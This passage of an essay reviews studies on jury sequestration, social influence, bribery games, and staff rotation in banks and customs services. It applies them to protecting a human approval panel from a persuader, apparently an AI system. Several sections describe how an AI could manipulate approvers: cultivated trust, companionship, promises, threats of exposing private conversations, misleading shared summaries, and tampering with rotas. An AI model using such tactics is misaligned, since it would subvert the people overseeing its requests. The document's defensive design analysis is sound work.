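New York once had the strictest jury sequestration rule in the country and sent about 12,000 jurors a year to hotels. In 1995 its legislature let judges send deliberating jurors home overnight, except in trials for the most serious crimes, and in 2001 it extended this discretion to all criminal trials. *People v Taylor* (Del Giudice, 2011), a trial judge's decision that recounts this history, puts the cost of sequestration before the 2001 change at about $4 million a year.

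The state's official report, *Separation and Sequestration of Deliberating Juries in Criminal Trials* (Lippman, 1997), found that the first stage saved over $1.85 million, about $1.4 million of it on security, without the predicted rise in mistrials. Del Giudice adds that jury tampering did not increase either, and calls the usefulness of sequestration "inconsequential".

The data do not fully support that conclusion. The first stage left out the most serious cases, in which an attacker would have the most reason to interfere. The records also include only tampering that somebody noticed. If a juror changes her mind after a conversation at home, the verdict looks like any other, so New York's experience is more reassuring about threats and bribes than about persuasion.

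Lippman also reports that people who could not stay in a hotel for family or religious reasons were now able to serve, which made juries more representative. Isolation can therefore help an attacker by shrinking the pool of potential approvers. If 20 of the 60 people in the example could not spend nights away, an attacker who knew this would need to sway 20 of the other 40, instead of 30 of all 60, for an even chance against a secret panel.

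### Phones and chatbots

Phones have made isolation more useful but harder to achieve. A juror at home in 1995 could avoid the newspaper, but Welty points out that smartphones and tablets now give jurors almost unlimited access to media reports, so a sequestered juror who keeps her phone is hardly isolated. Del Giudice makes jurors switch off their devices in court and collects them during deliberations. An approval panel that can decide in an afternoon could do the same and get much of the benefit of sequestration at almost no cost. This works less well for decisions that take several days, because the members get their phones back every evening.

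Jurors can also ask chatbots about a case. Half of Americans reported having used one in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, according to National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026). In June 2026, a prospective juror in a Georgia murder trial asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others waiting for jury selection. The judge held the juror in contempt, released the whole group and rescheduled the trial for November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026). Sequestering the jury after selection would have been too late, because the juror had already looked for information without being approached by anyone.

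### Estimates made alone and together

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on what happens when people see each other's answers. In Zurich, 144 students in groups of 12 answered six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. They sat in separate cubicles, gave five estimates in a row for each question, and earned money for accuracy. For two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's estimates.

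When students could see other people's answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly.

The researchers explain this with an identity in which errors are squared:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110, so the collective squared error is 10² = 100. The average individual squared error is 1,500, and the diversity, which is the average squared distance from 110, is 1,400. If they compare notes and revise their guesses to 105, 110 and 115, the average individual error drops to about 117 and the diversity to about 17, but the collective error is still 100 because their average is still 110. Someone reading the revised guesses would see close agreement, even though their range excludes the right answer.

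Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence can improve a group's estimates. Participants in groups of 40 estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal. Each gave one answer alone, then revised it twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In decentralised groups, everyone had four connections. In centralised groups, one person was connected to all 39 others, who saw only that person's answer.

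In the decentralised groups, the error of the group's mean fell in 12 of 13 trials, and its average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations. The spread of answers shrank much more, from 0.96 to 0.55. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports that influence undermined accuracy in centralised groups.

These two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lorenz and colleagues also saw a slight fall in collective error, and in both experiments agreement grew much faster than accuracy. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on the combination of network structure and people's first estimates. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*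 explains that when a crowd starts out biased, interaction concentrates its answers around the wrong value.

Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to people with accurate first answers, who tended to revise them less and so drew the others' answers towards theirs. An approver who has been swayed and won't change their mind could draw a panel towards the wrong decision in the same way. An AI assistant that all the approvers consult resembles the person at the centre of the centralised network. However, no one in these experiments was trying to mislead the group, and the participants guessed numbers instead of voting on an action.

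### The Delphi method and sealed votes

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts influence one another without meeting. A facilitator sends them a questionnaire, which they answer separately. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for a few rounds or until the answers stop changing much. The result is usually the median of the final answers.

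Anonymity in a Delphi process prevents a famous or forceful expert from winning by reputation. But the Zurich students who saw only the group's average were in much the same position as Delphi experts who don't see each other's reasons, so convergence over the rounds is poor evidence that the experts are right. The facilitator also decides what goes into the summary. If an AI system writes it, that system can influence every member at once.

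A sealed first vote is simpler. Each approver votes before learning how anyone else has voted, and a clerk or a computer system locks the vote. This records what the approvers thought before they could influence each other. It limits that influence on the decision, though, only if the first vote helps determine the outcome.

### False facts introduced during discussion

Discussion can also change what people remember. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which mock jurors read a transcript from a fictional sexual assault trial and then encountered false statements about the evidence.

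In the first experiment, 275 people joined a text chat with two simulated jurors they believed were real. A moderator asked eight questions about the case. The participant always answered first, and the simulated jurors then gave false answers to four of the questions. Participants were more likely to misremember the false details as trial evidence when the details favoured the prosecution than when they favoured the defence or contradicted each other. The direction of the misinformation made no difference to participants' judgments of the case. But every participant encountered some misinformation, so this doesn't show that misinformation had no effect.

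In the second experiment, 339 participants read a deliberation instead of taking part in one. This time they were more likely to misremember the false details that favoured the defence, and those details moved their judgments towards the defence. A judge's instruction about misinformation made no difference. Because the two experiments had different results for which false details people misremember, they are better evidence that discussion can create false memories than of when it will.

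An approval panel would be safer if it kept the documents at hand during the discussion and looked up disputed facts. Approvers can do this more easily than mock jurors who have only their memories.

### What isolated approvers cannot tell each other

If approvers never talk, one approver's discovery can't help the others. Suppose a request rests on a lie, each of five approvers has an independent 50% chance of discovering it, and those who miss it vote yes. If they vote without discussion and the majority decides, the request passes half the time. If they talk first, and anyone who finds the lie can prove it to the rest, the request passes only when all five miss it, about 3% of the time.

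Isolated approvers also can't warn one another that someone has tried to persuade them. If they can talk, a persuader who tells each of them a different story risks exposure as soon as two of them compare what they heard.

But discussion doesn't guarantee that people share what they know. Cullen and colleagues cite research that group members are less likely to mention facts that only they know. Jurors may also keep quiet about misconduct. In a New York case excerpted in the New York Appellate Digest (2026), one juror made improper comments to the others. The judge had instructed jurors to report attempts to influence the jury, but many hesitated to tell her and some denied having heard anything. An organisation should therefore ask every approver directly who has contacted them about the request, and give them someone outside the panel to tell.

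A panel can keep most of the benefits of both independence and discussion by working in this order:

1. Each approver reads the request alone and submits a sealed vote, with the facts behind it and where they came from.
2. A clerk circulates the facts but not the votes.
3. The members discuss the request and check disputed facts.
4. They vote again by name, and anyone who has changed sides records why.

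Cullen and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 31% of juries concentrate on reaching a verdict instead of examining the evidence. Announcing an early majority could encourage this, which is a reason to keep the first votes sealed during the discussion.

The request should pass only if it gets three yes votes in each round. Panel members can then reject a request after discussing it, but they can't approve one that failed the first vote. The table compares this rule with the alternatives. Its middle column uses the earlier pessimistic assumption that six of the 60 people are swayed and that any two of them on a panel can always win over a third member.

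| Voting rule | Risk from swayed members | Risk from the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed vote, no discussion | 0.54% | 50% |
| Discussion, then one vote | 7.4% | 3% |
| Sealed vote, discussion, final vote, with a majority needed in both | 0.54% | 3% |

A sealed vote can also reject good requests. If each member has a 30% chance of misunderstanding a good request at first, 16% of such requests fail the sealed vote, even if discussion would have convinced everyone. If a request fails the first vote but passes the second, the organisation could send it to a newly drawn panel, which follows the same procedure. In this example, that would reduce the share of good requests rejected to about 3% and raise the risk from swayed members only to 0.58%. No experiment has tested this sequence against a persuader.

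### Separate sources of facts

The 3% in the table holds only if the members look for the lie in different places. If all five rely on the same AI summary or display, they will all find the lie or all miss it, and the request will pass half the time, with or without discussion. With separate sources, one member can find the lie when others miss it, and discussion lets that member tell the rest.

Members all have to read the same request, so they can't be completely separated, but they can check it in different ways. For a payment, one might call the supplier, another read the original contract and a third ask the engineer who ordered the parts. Those who use AI assistants could use different ones, or wait to use one until they have submitted their sealed votes. If the members divide the checks, a swayed member could report one she never made, so each member should attach the evidence, and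 someone else should repeat any check on which the decision depends.

Isolation and sealed voting preserve the differences that approvers bring with them but don't create disagreement. If a message swayed all five approvers before the draw, all five will sincerely vote yes. Their votes may even make the decision look safer, because people who never spoke to each other appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.

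## Bribery games with rotating officials

Isolation and sealed votes protect one decision at a time, while rotation is meant for a long series of decisions in which an outsider would otherwise keep meeting the same official and they would learn what to expect from each other. In 1998 the German government ordered federal employees in jobs especially vulnerable to corruption, such as public procurement, to change posts every five years, according to *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4.

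When Abbink wrote *Staff Rotation* (1999), he knew of no earlier study of whether rotating officials reduces bribery. Field data are hard to use because people hide bribes, and because governments tend to act after a scandal, when officials are more careful anyway. Abbink therefore tested rotation in a laboratory at the University of Bonn.

### The firm's offer and the official's choice

The game has two players, a firm and a public official, although the instructions called them player 1 and player 2 and never mentioned bribery. They earn talers, which the researchers exchange for cash at the end. Each round has up to four steps:

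1. The firm offers the official between 0 and 9 talers. Any offer above zero costs the firm a fee of 2 talers, even if the official refuses it.
2. The official accepts or refuses. If she accepts, the firm pays and she receives three times the amount, on the theory that the same sum matters more to an official than to a company.
3. After an accepted bribe, a computer draws a random number. With a probability of 0.3%, both players lose everything they have earned in the game and drop out.
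4. The official makes an honest or a harmful choice. The honest choice pays both players 36 talers. The harmful one pays the firm 56 and the official 30, and takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

Suppose the firm offers 6 talers and the official accepts and makes the harmful choice. The firm ends up with 56 − 2 − 6 = 48 talers and the official with 30 + 18 = 48, so both get more than the 36 each would get from honesty. The other participants lose 48 talers in total.

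But the firm can't enforce the deal. Once the official has her 18 talers, the honest choice gives her 54 and the harmful one 48. A purely selfish official therefore chooses honestly whatever the firm has paid. A firm that foresees this offers nothing, because even a refused offer costs it 2 talers.

*An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999) proves that perfectly selfish and rational players would also avoid bribery if the same pair played 30 rounds. In the last round the official has no future bribes to lose, so she would keep the money and choose honestly, and the firm therefore wouldn't pay. Since no bribe will be paid in round 30, the same reasoning rules out bribery in round 29, and so on back to the first round. Theory therefore predicts no bribery with or without rotation.

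Real players are more trusting, and they have reason to be when the same firm and official stay paired. An official who regularly takes 6 talers and returns the favour earns 12 more per round than an honest one. If she takes the money without returning the favour, she gains another 6 once but risks losing 12 in every later round. She doesn't run that risk if she will face a different firm next time.

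### Fixed pairs compared with strangers

For the fixed pairs, Abbink used data from the original study, in which 18 pairs played together for 30 rounds. For rotation, he recruited 54 new participants, divided them into nine groups of three firms and three officials, and randomly rematched firms with officials within each group every round. People in the same group influence each other's later behaviour, so each group counts as only one independent observation.

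| | Same partner throughout | New match every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with a harmful choice | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per person per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |
| Independent observations | 18 | 9 |

With rotation, offers fell by 44% and harmful choices by 67%, both statistically significant differences. Officials refused bribes about as often as with fixed partners but were less likely to return the favour. Firms offered 6.8 talers for each harmful choice they got with fixed partners, and 11.5 with rotation.

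This uncertainty makes bribery a bad investment. A firm whose offer of 6 talers is accepted spends 8, including the fee, and gains 20 if the official makes the harmful choice. It needs more than a 40% chance of success to profit on average.

The fixed pairs were sharply split, which the averages do not show. In eight of the 18, the official made the harmful choice in at least 70% of rounds, while in six she did so in 7% or fewer. With so few pairs, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Abbink also describes his procedure as an idealised form of rotation. It rematches players for every decision, which is far stricter than moving officials every five years, because five years gives a firm plenty of time to get to know an official.

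If the same rates applied to a panel of five whose members acted independently, a briber who approached all of them would win a majority 38% of the time with fixed partners and 2.3% of the time with rotation. Officials who decide together may not act independently, though. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) found that requiring two officials to decide together increased corruption in a standard bribery game. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both in giving bribes and in taking them.

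In *Do two bribe less than one*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) found that requiring two people on the briber's side made no difference in a single encounter but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. These experiments are a reason to doubt that a second signature always helps against bribery, and another argument for having approvers vote separately before they talk.

### Variants in China, Germany and the Czech Republic

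Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, ran bribery experiments with fixed and changing partners in both countries. In both, officials were more likely to take a bribe without returning the favour when partners changed. German firms seem to have expected this, since they offered fewer and smaller bribes under rotation. Chinese firms did not significantly reduce their bribes.

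According to U4's summary, Bühren's explanation is guanxi, a Chinese term for strong social ties of reciprocity and trust. A firm used to such ties may expect even a stranger to return a favour. However, finding a significant effect in one country but not in another doesn't by itself show that the countries differ.

*Biases About Bribery in Certain Countries Facilitate Corruption* (ECONtribute, 2023) describes an international experiment in which people more often tried to bribe officials they expected to accept. Their expectations about officials of certain nationalities did not match how those officials behaved. Rotation can therefore make officials less corruptible without discouraging people from trying to bribe them.

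In the Czech experiment, reported in *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe* (Fišar, Krčál and colleagues, 2019), officials had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe, which removed the temptation to cheat the firm. Rotation reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted and the number of harmful decisions, but just as many firms offered bribes. Fišar and colleagues say the results fit a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and make them less often when they would lose more.

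An organisation that rotates its approvers should therefore not take continued attempts to influence them as evidence that rotation has failed. A fall in attempts also doesn't show that the approvers have become harder to influence.

### Friends who stay loyal under rotation

Abbink's participants started as strangers, whereas Murray, Frijters and Vorster (2015), in *Give and You Shall Receive*, tested how rotation affects people who already have a tacit agreement to help each other. Their 160 students played in groups of four. In each round, one player gave a bonus of 25 units to one of the others, who then chose in the next round. Everyone also earned one, two or three units, depending on how productive the chosen player was in that round. Picking the most productive player was best for the group, but two players could earn much more by passing the bonus back and forth.

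After 25 rounds, half of the groups switched to a form of rotation. The player who received the bonus made the next choice only half the time, and otherwise another member was picked at random to make it. Among groups of strangers, the share of rounds spent in such alliances fell from 26% to 11%. Part of that fall is automatic, because giving somebody else a turn interrupts the exchange. The share of choices that went to the most productive player hardly changed, moving from 60% to 62%.

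In other groups, the researchers gave players a short story saying which other player was their friend. These pairs stayed loyal under rotation. The number of alliances per group rose from 1.2 to 1.5 because both pairs of friends rewarded each other when they got a turn. The share of choices that went to the most productive player fell from 47% to 42%, but this change was not statistically significant. Only six groups of friends played under rotation, so the evidence is weak.

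Murray and colleagues conclude that rotation slows the formation of new alliances but does not break existing ones. The published version, *The back-scratching game* (2017), reports that random rotation was ineffective whether it began before or after players had a chance to form alliances, but that smaller bonuses reduced alliances.

The difference from Abbink's result probably has a lot to do with whether players could recognise each other. Murray's players stayed in the same group of four and could identify each other by coloured shapes. Abbink's firms also met the same three officials about ten times each, but they didn't know it. His experiment stopped people from recognising a former partner, which an organisation rotating 60 colleagues through five seats cannot do.

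### An approver who expects nothing in return

An official who does a favor for a briber in the hope of another bribe has a reason to stop when the briber can no longer reward her. But an approver who sincerely believes that a request is good will vote yes even if she never hears from the persuader again. Rotation may remove her from the panel before the vote, but it doesn't weaken her belief.

A penalty for corruption can reduce bribery, but it is unlikely to deter an approver who has been persuaded, because she thinks she is doing her job. In the original bribery game, a 0.3% risk of disqualification cut the average offer from 4.52 to 2.93 talers and harmful choices from 65% to 43%. The harm to other participants had almost no effect on offers or choices.

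An attempt at persuasion can also cost an AI system much less than a bribe offer costs a firm. In Abbink's experiment, the firm had to risk 8 talers to offer 6, so not knowing how a stranger would respond could deter it. An AI system that can write another message for a fraction of a cent can keep trying even if it very rarely succeeds, as long as approvers don't report it. The Czech firms kept making offers that officials rarely accepted, and an automated persuader would have even less reason to stop.

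The bribery games give no reason to expect rotation to stop a broadcast, a misleading report or a single persuasive conversation, because none of these depends on an exchange of favours.

### Cultivation, companionship, promises and threats

Some persuasion does depend on a relationship. An AI system might give an approver good advice on small matters for months before misleading her about a large one. The attacker in the bribery game likewise gives something first and benefits later. If a new approver has no history with the system, it has to build trust again, so rotation could help for much the same reason as it did in Bonn.

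For rotation to work, the relationship has to end when the term does. A customs officer who moves to another town leaves the local traders behind, but an approver who leaves a panel may keep the same AI assistant, and her successor may already have used it for years. The assistant then resembles a middleman with ties to all the officials. U4 describes an economic model by Bayar in which rotation can, under some conditions, increase corruption through intermediaries. To end the relationship, an organisation would have to rotate the assistant too, or at least give each new approver one with no memory of earlier conversations with her.

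Companionship is harder to disrupt because an approver may do a friend a favour without wanting anything back. *Friend or foe* reports an experiment in which researchers created social ties between evaluators and the people whose performance they judged. Evaluators favoured people they had ties with when bribes were impossible, but money replaced the ties as the source of bias once bribes were possible. Together with the loyal pairs in Murray's experiment, this suggests that rotation would have to come before an approver grows attached to an assistant, though none of the experiments here involved an AI companion.

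A promised bribe can sway an official who has no earlier relationship with the briber. In *Bribery*, Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016) had two participants compete for a prize and let them bribe the referee who chose the winner. Bribes distorted the referee's judgment when she could keep only the winner's bribe, but not when she kept both. An experiment in an Indian market confirmed the result. Gneezy and colleagues conclude that the referees acted out of greed rather than a wish to return a favour, although a referee who has accepted money from both sides may also feel that she owes them equally.

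An attacker could likewise promise an approver a job, or a donation to a cause she cares about, if the request passes. Rotation helps if she doubts that a stranger will keep the promise. It helps much less if the promise comes from a widely used AI system known for keeping its word, because each new approver can rely on the same reputation.

Threats can also replace trust in a corrupt deal. In Lambsdorff and Frank's *Corrupt Reciprocity*, students playing businesspeople were often willing to spend resources to punish officials who took a bribe and didn't deliver. An approver who has told an AI assistant something embarrassing could be threatened with exposure even after moving to another post, because the move would not delete the conversation.

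Researchers could separate these cases by adapting Abbink's game, replacing the bribe with an AI system's arguments. They could compare officials who keep the same AI partner with officials who get a new one each round. In a third group, officials would change but the AI would keep its records of everyone. If harmful choices fell only when the AI lost its records, organisations would know they need to rotate AI assistants as well as people.

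## Bank and customs data on mandatory leave and rotation

In the bribery games, rotation worked because a firm and an official couldn't count on meeting again. Banks also take employees off their jobs so that whoever fills in may notice anything they were hiding.

### Two weeks away from the desk

In its 1996 *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (SR 96-37), the Federal Reserve asks US banks to keep employees in sensitive positions, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. It reasons that most frauds need the constant presence of the person committing them. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance after illegal activity caused large trading losses, and revised it in October 2025 to remove references to reputational risk.

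Suppose a clerk who records customers' payments steals $5,000 that customer A sent in. To hide the theft, she credits A with the next payment from customer B, and later credits B with money from customer C. She has to keep doing this because some account is always $5,000 short. If she goes away for two weeks, her stand-in credits each payment to the customer who sent it, and the shortfall stays in one account. That customer gets a reminder for a bill he has already paid, and complains.

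Each condition in the guidance blocks a way to keep such a scheme going. The absence must be long enough for all pending transactions to clear, or the clerk could arrange the accounts before she leaves. The bank must block her remote access, and her colleagues must not act on her instructions. Another employee must also process her daily work, because nobody would discover the scheme if the work waited for her return. Small banks may rotate duties continuously instead. Managers who grant exceptions should document them and tell the internal auditors.

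The logic is convincing, but the Federal Reserve offers no figures to support it and describes no case in which a stand-in uncovered a fraud.

### Lower losses where staff take leave

For its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected its members' descriptions of 2,402 frauds by employees, managers and owners that the members had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. In 27% of the cases, the victim organisation had job rotation or mandatory leave. The median loss was $65,000 in organisations with this control, 49% lower than the $128,000 in those without it. The typical fraud lasted eight months with the control and twelve without.

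These figures don't show that rotation or leave halves losses, partly because the data include only detected frauds. For example, two organisations might each suffer five frauds, costing $20,000, $40,000, $65,000, $128,000 and $300,000. The first requires leave, and stand-ins help to uncover all five. The second doesn't require leave, and only the three largest are detected. The median detected loss is $65,000 in the first organisation and $128,000 in the second, although both lost the same amount. Finding the smaller frauds is still useful, but it didn't reduce losses in this example.

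The comparison could also be biased in the other direction and understate the benefit of mandatory leave. If the prospect of leave deters people from stealing small sums, those frauds never occur and so can't lower the median loss.

Organisations with this control also differ from the rest. Of those with fewer than 100 employees, 8% had it, compared with 32% of larger ones. Size alone probably doesn't explain the lower losses, because the median loss was about the same in the smallest organisations ($126,000) as in those with at least 10,000 employees ($123,000). General good management is a more likely explanation. All 18 controls that ACFE examined were associated with lower median losses, including employee support programmes, where the difference was 36%. Such programmes may keep a few people from stealing out of desperation, but they involve no checks on the accounts. Organisations that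 pay for them are probably more careful in other ways too.

The survey also combines rotation and leave into a single control, so we can't tell which matters more. Neither would help much if the stand-in were an accomplice. The median loss was $324,000 in frauds with three or more perpetrators and $55,000 in frauds with one.

### Loan officers who expected a successor

Stronger evidence comes from a large multinational bank in Argentina. *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied the bank's loan officers, who recommended how much to lend to small and medium-sized firms. Every month, they also rated each firm's risk from 1 (safest) to 3. Firms in default automatically got a 4 or 5.

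The bank's rules recommended that no officer handle the same firm for more than three years. A pairing that reached its 34th month had a 58% chance of ending within the next three months. The timing depended only on when the officer had taken over the firm, so a firm in trouble was no more likely than a healthy one to be near the three-year limit. The researchers could also compare the bank's ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms in a public credit register.

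The 2008 working version of the paper, which covers 100 officers and 1,248 firms, measures how well the ratings predicted default within a year. At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, firms rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1, after adjusting for other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year the difference had vanished, so the choice between 1 and 2 no longer helped the bank predict default beyond what it could learn from the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when rotation was near, the difference was 28 points. Officers' ratings also became more pessimistic on average during that year.

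Officers the bank left in place after the three years had shown the same pattern, so the prospect of rotation was enough to change their reports. The bank's computer-generated ratings, based on each firm's accounts and repayment history, showed no such pattern. Hertzberg and colleagues conclude that officers already had the bad news in the second year and were withholding it.

### Why it paid to confess first

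Their explanation is that a bad loan reflects badly on the officer who recommended it. If she reports that a firm is in trouble, she shows that she can spot problems but also suggests that she chooses borrowers poorly. A successor has no such conflict, because he didn't recommend the loan.

A simplified version of the model shows how the successor changes the first officer's choice. Suppose the bank thinks the first officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled officer's loans are sound 70% of the time and an unskilled officer's 30%. When a loan is bad, a skilled officer notices 65% of the time and an unskilled one 35%. The bank expects officers to report whatever they notice, and judges her skill on that assumption.

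| What happens after she notices a bad loan | Bank's estimate that she is skilled |
|---|---|
| She reports it | 44% |
| She hides it and has no successor | 52% |
| She hides it and her successor reports it | 19% |
| She hides it and her successor misses it | 59% |

Without a successor, hiding the problem is better for her reputation than reporting it (52% against 44%). A successor with an even chance of noticing the problem lowers her average from hiding it to 39%, so she does better to report it herself.

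The officers' careers fit this account. The researchers had no data on pay, so they gauged the bank's confidence in an officer by the number of firms and loans she managed. An officer who downgraded a firm in her third year with it later managed about 15% fewer firms. If her successor made the downgrade instead, the damage to her career was several times greater. (The working version gives two to four times in one place and four to five in another.) New officers who downgraded a firm within six months of taking over suffered no harm to their careers. Downgrades were about ten times as common shortly before the rotation date as shortly after it, which suggests that most officers preferred to downgrade a firm themselves rather than leave it to their successors.

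This evidence is much better than the fraud statistics, but it comes from one bank with one rule, so it can't show whether two-year terms would have worked better. Rotation had no visible effect on the oldest quarter of officers, those over 38, whose reputations were presumably secure. An organisation that fills its panels with senior people near the end of their careers might gain little from the threat of a successor.

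Officers became candid only as rotation approached, and their ratings were least informative roughly a year before it. An approver who knows the rotation date can therefore spend a long time hoping that a problem will solve itself. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest rotating officers at random, which would maintain the threat while moving fewer people. For an approval panel, randomly reviewing past decisions could have much the same effect without moving anybody.

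### Examiners who get to know a bank too well

Bank examiners are a closer match for approvers won over without a bribe. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020), from the US Congress's audit office, looks at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which then supervised about 3,300 banks. The report is about regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry's interests at the public's expense. Banks can capture examiners with job offers, but also by using their status to impress them, building personal relationships, and making cooperation pleasant and confrontation unpleasant. An examiner influenced in these ways may sincerely think she is being reasonable.

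The FDIC limits the examiner in charge of a large bank to five years, followed by at least two years away from that bank. Since 2019, it has limited the examiner in charge of a small bank to two consecutive examinations. Case managers review examiners' draft reports and can change the proposed ratings, but GAO reported in 2024 that the FDIC did not limit how long they could oversee the same large bank. The two other federal bank regulators rotated people in similar jobs every five years.

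American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that several examiners told GAO auditors that managers had overridden their assessments of a bank without consulting the team or adequately justifying the change. The FDIC disagreed with GAO's recommendation to rotate case managers, and GAO was still pressing for it in June 2026. If only the examiners rotate, a persuader can concentrate on the manager who can change their conclusions. An organisation that rotates its approvers should therefore also rotate anyone who can overrule them or rewrite the request before they see it.

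None of this shows that rotation makes examiners stricter. For the 2020 report, GAO read the files of ten banks and interviewed 44 examination staff, but it didn't compare the decisions of examiners who rotated with those of examiners who stayed.

The files were a weak point. In two of the eight small-bank examinations that GAO checked, the final report left out some of the high-risk areas in the plan, although according to the paperwork the team had followed it. The FDIC also deleted some examination documents after a single cycle for banks with satisfactory or better ratings. An examiner who rated a bank too generously could therefore cause evidence against her own rating to be deleted sooner. A successor can question only what the organisation has kept. Because an attacker wants approvals, it would be safer to keep records of approvals longer than records of refusals.

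### Customs posts for sale

Customs services move officials between offices to break up corrupt relationships with traders and smugglers. The practice is widespread, but there is little evidence for it. U4 cites a 2017 literature review that found no qualitative or quantitative field studies of staff rotation.

Moldova's customs service rotated 168 people in the second half of 2002. After replacing 80% of the staff in the city of Cahul, it reported that the office collected more revenue in a week than in the previous month. That is more than four times the earlier weekly rate, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the figure covers one week at one office and comes from the service that ordered the rotation. The new officials may have been honest, or they may not yet have met the local smugglers. The evidence from Kenya is only opinion, with 70% of 107 people in various customs roles agreeing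 that rotation had increased revenue.

The failures that U4 collects are more informative because they show how people got round the policy. In Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks were strong enough to adapt quickly when officials moved to new border crossings. When bribery is common throughout a service, replacements bring it with them. In the Chinese city of Shenzhen, several rounds of rotation didn't stop corruption in one customs division, which had copied its bribery practices from other divisions.

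Rotation also gives power to whoever decides the postings. Customs officials in Benin paid bribes to get lucrative posts and then became more corrupt there, partly to recover the money. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold the secret rotation schedule to organised criminals, so they knew which officials were working where. Some border agencies in the European Union have used transfers to punish petty corruption, but corrupt superiors could just as easily use them to punish subordinates who refuse to take part. In a study of the Turkish national police, most participants thought their superiors often applied rotation unfairly. One admitted getting a fake health report to avoid a move he considered a politically motivated demotion. Romania repealed mandatory rotation for sensitive public posts in 2016, partly because people associated it with punishment under communism.

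An approval panel has the same weakness if a manager chooses who rotates on and off, because a manager who knows which people favour a request can seat three of them at once. A persuader could also get an honest manager to make the same change by arguing that three stubborn approvers are tired and due for a break, and recommending three replacements with relevant experience. If the organisation uses an AI system to plan its rotas, the persuader may be able to change the panel without asking the manager.

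The World Customs Organization recommends that transfer policies be transparent and free of favouritism. Too much transparency, however, would give outsiders the same information that the Mexican secretary sold. An organisation can avoid this by publishing the rules for when terms end and how replacements are chosen, but choosing the approvers by lottery and keeping their names secret until they have voted. Anyone who removes an approver before her term ends should have to give reasons to someone outside the panel.

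### What is left to find when the approver was sincere

An approver who has been sincerely persuaded has no false accounts for a stand-in to find, and once she has approved a request she doesn't need to do anything more. If she takes two weeks' leave once a year, a stand-in does her job for only 4% of the time, so a persuader with a single harmful request can submit it while she is at work. Leave is more useful when a dangerous activity needs repeated consent, such as access to a laboratory that approvers must renew every week, because a stand-in would then have to decide whether to renew it.

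The threat of a successor shouldn't deter her either, since she expects any sensible successor to agree with her. It might still work on an approver who has begun to have doubts and who, like the loan officer with a bad loan, is responsible for the decision and has a reason to keep quiet. Before each term ends, an organisation could ask approvers which of their approvals they are least sure about, and promise not to hold the answer against them. The Argentine bank got candid reports even though it penalised them, so an organisation that doesn't penalise them might get them earlier.

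A successor can examine the approver's reasoning. If the approver wrote that a supplier had passed a safety inspection, the successor can call the inspector. If the approver wrote only that the benefits seemed to outweigh the risks, the successor may disagree, but nobody can show who was right. *Costs of Job Rotation*, another study of loan officers, makes a similar distinction. Officers are disciplined by the fear of a successor who can verify what they knew. When the successor can't verify it, the bank doesn't know which of the two to blame for a bad result, and officers may put in less effort. This is another reason for approvers to record the facts behind each vote and where those facts came from.

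A successor also has to reread enough decisions to find the bad ones. Suppose a persuader obtained five bad approvals among an approver's last 50, and the successor has an even chance of recognising each one he rereads. He will find at least one 42% of the time if he rereads ten of the 50 at random, and 97% of the time if he rereads them all. Rereading comes too late for irreversible actions, but it could reveal the persuader's campaign while other requests are still waiting.

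A new approver's disagreement with a predecessor's decisions would be weak evidence that someone had persuaded the predecessor, because newcomers tend to be cautious. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* looks at Indian banks where a new chief executive took over because the previous one had reached retirement age, so the change had nothing to do with the bank's performance. The new chief executives set aside more money for future bad loans and cut lending. The study concludes that they were protecting themselves because they knew little about the bank, and rules out that they were cleaning up loans their predecessors had kept alive artificially. A new approver might reject old decisions for the same reason. To allow for this, an organisation could mix the predecessor's approvals with other people's, without saying whose they were. If the new approver rejects 20% of everyone else's approvals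 but 50% of the predecessor's, the difference is worth investigating.

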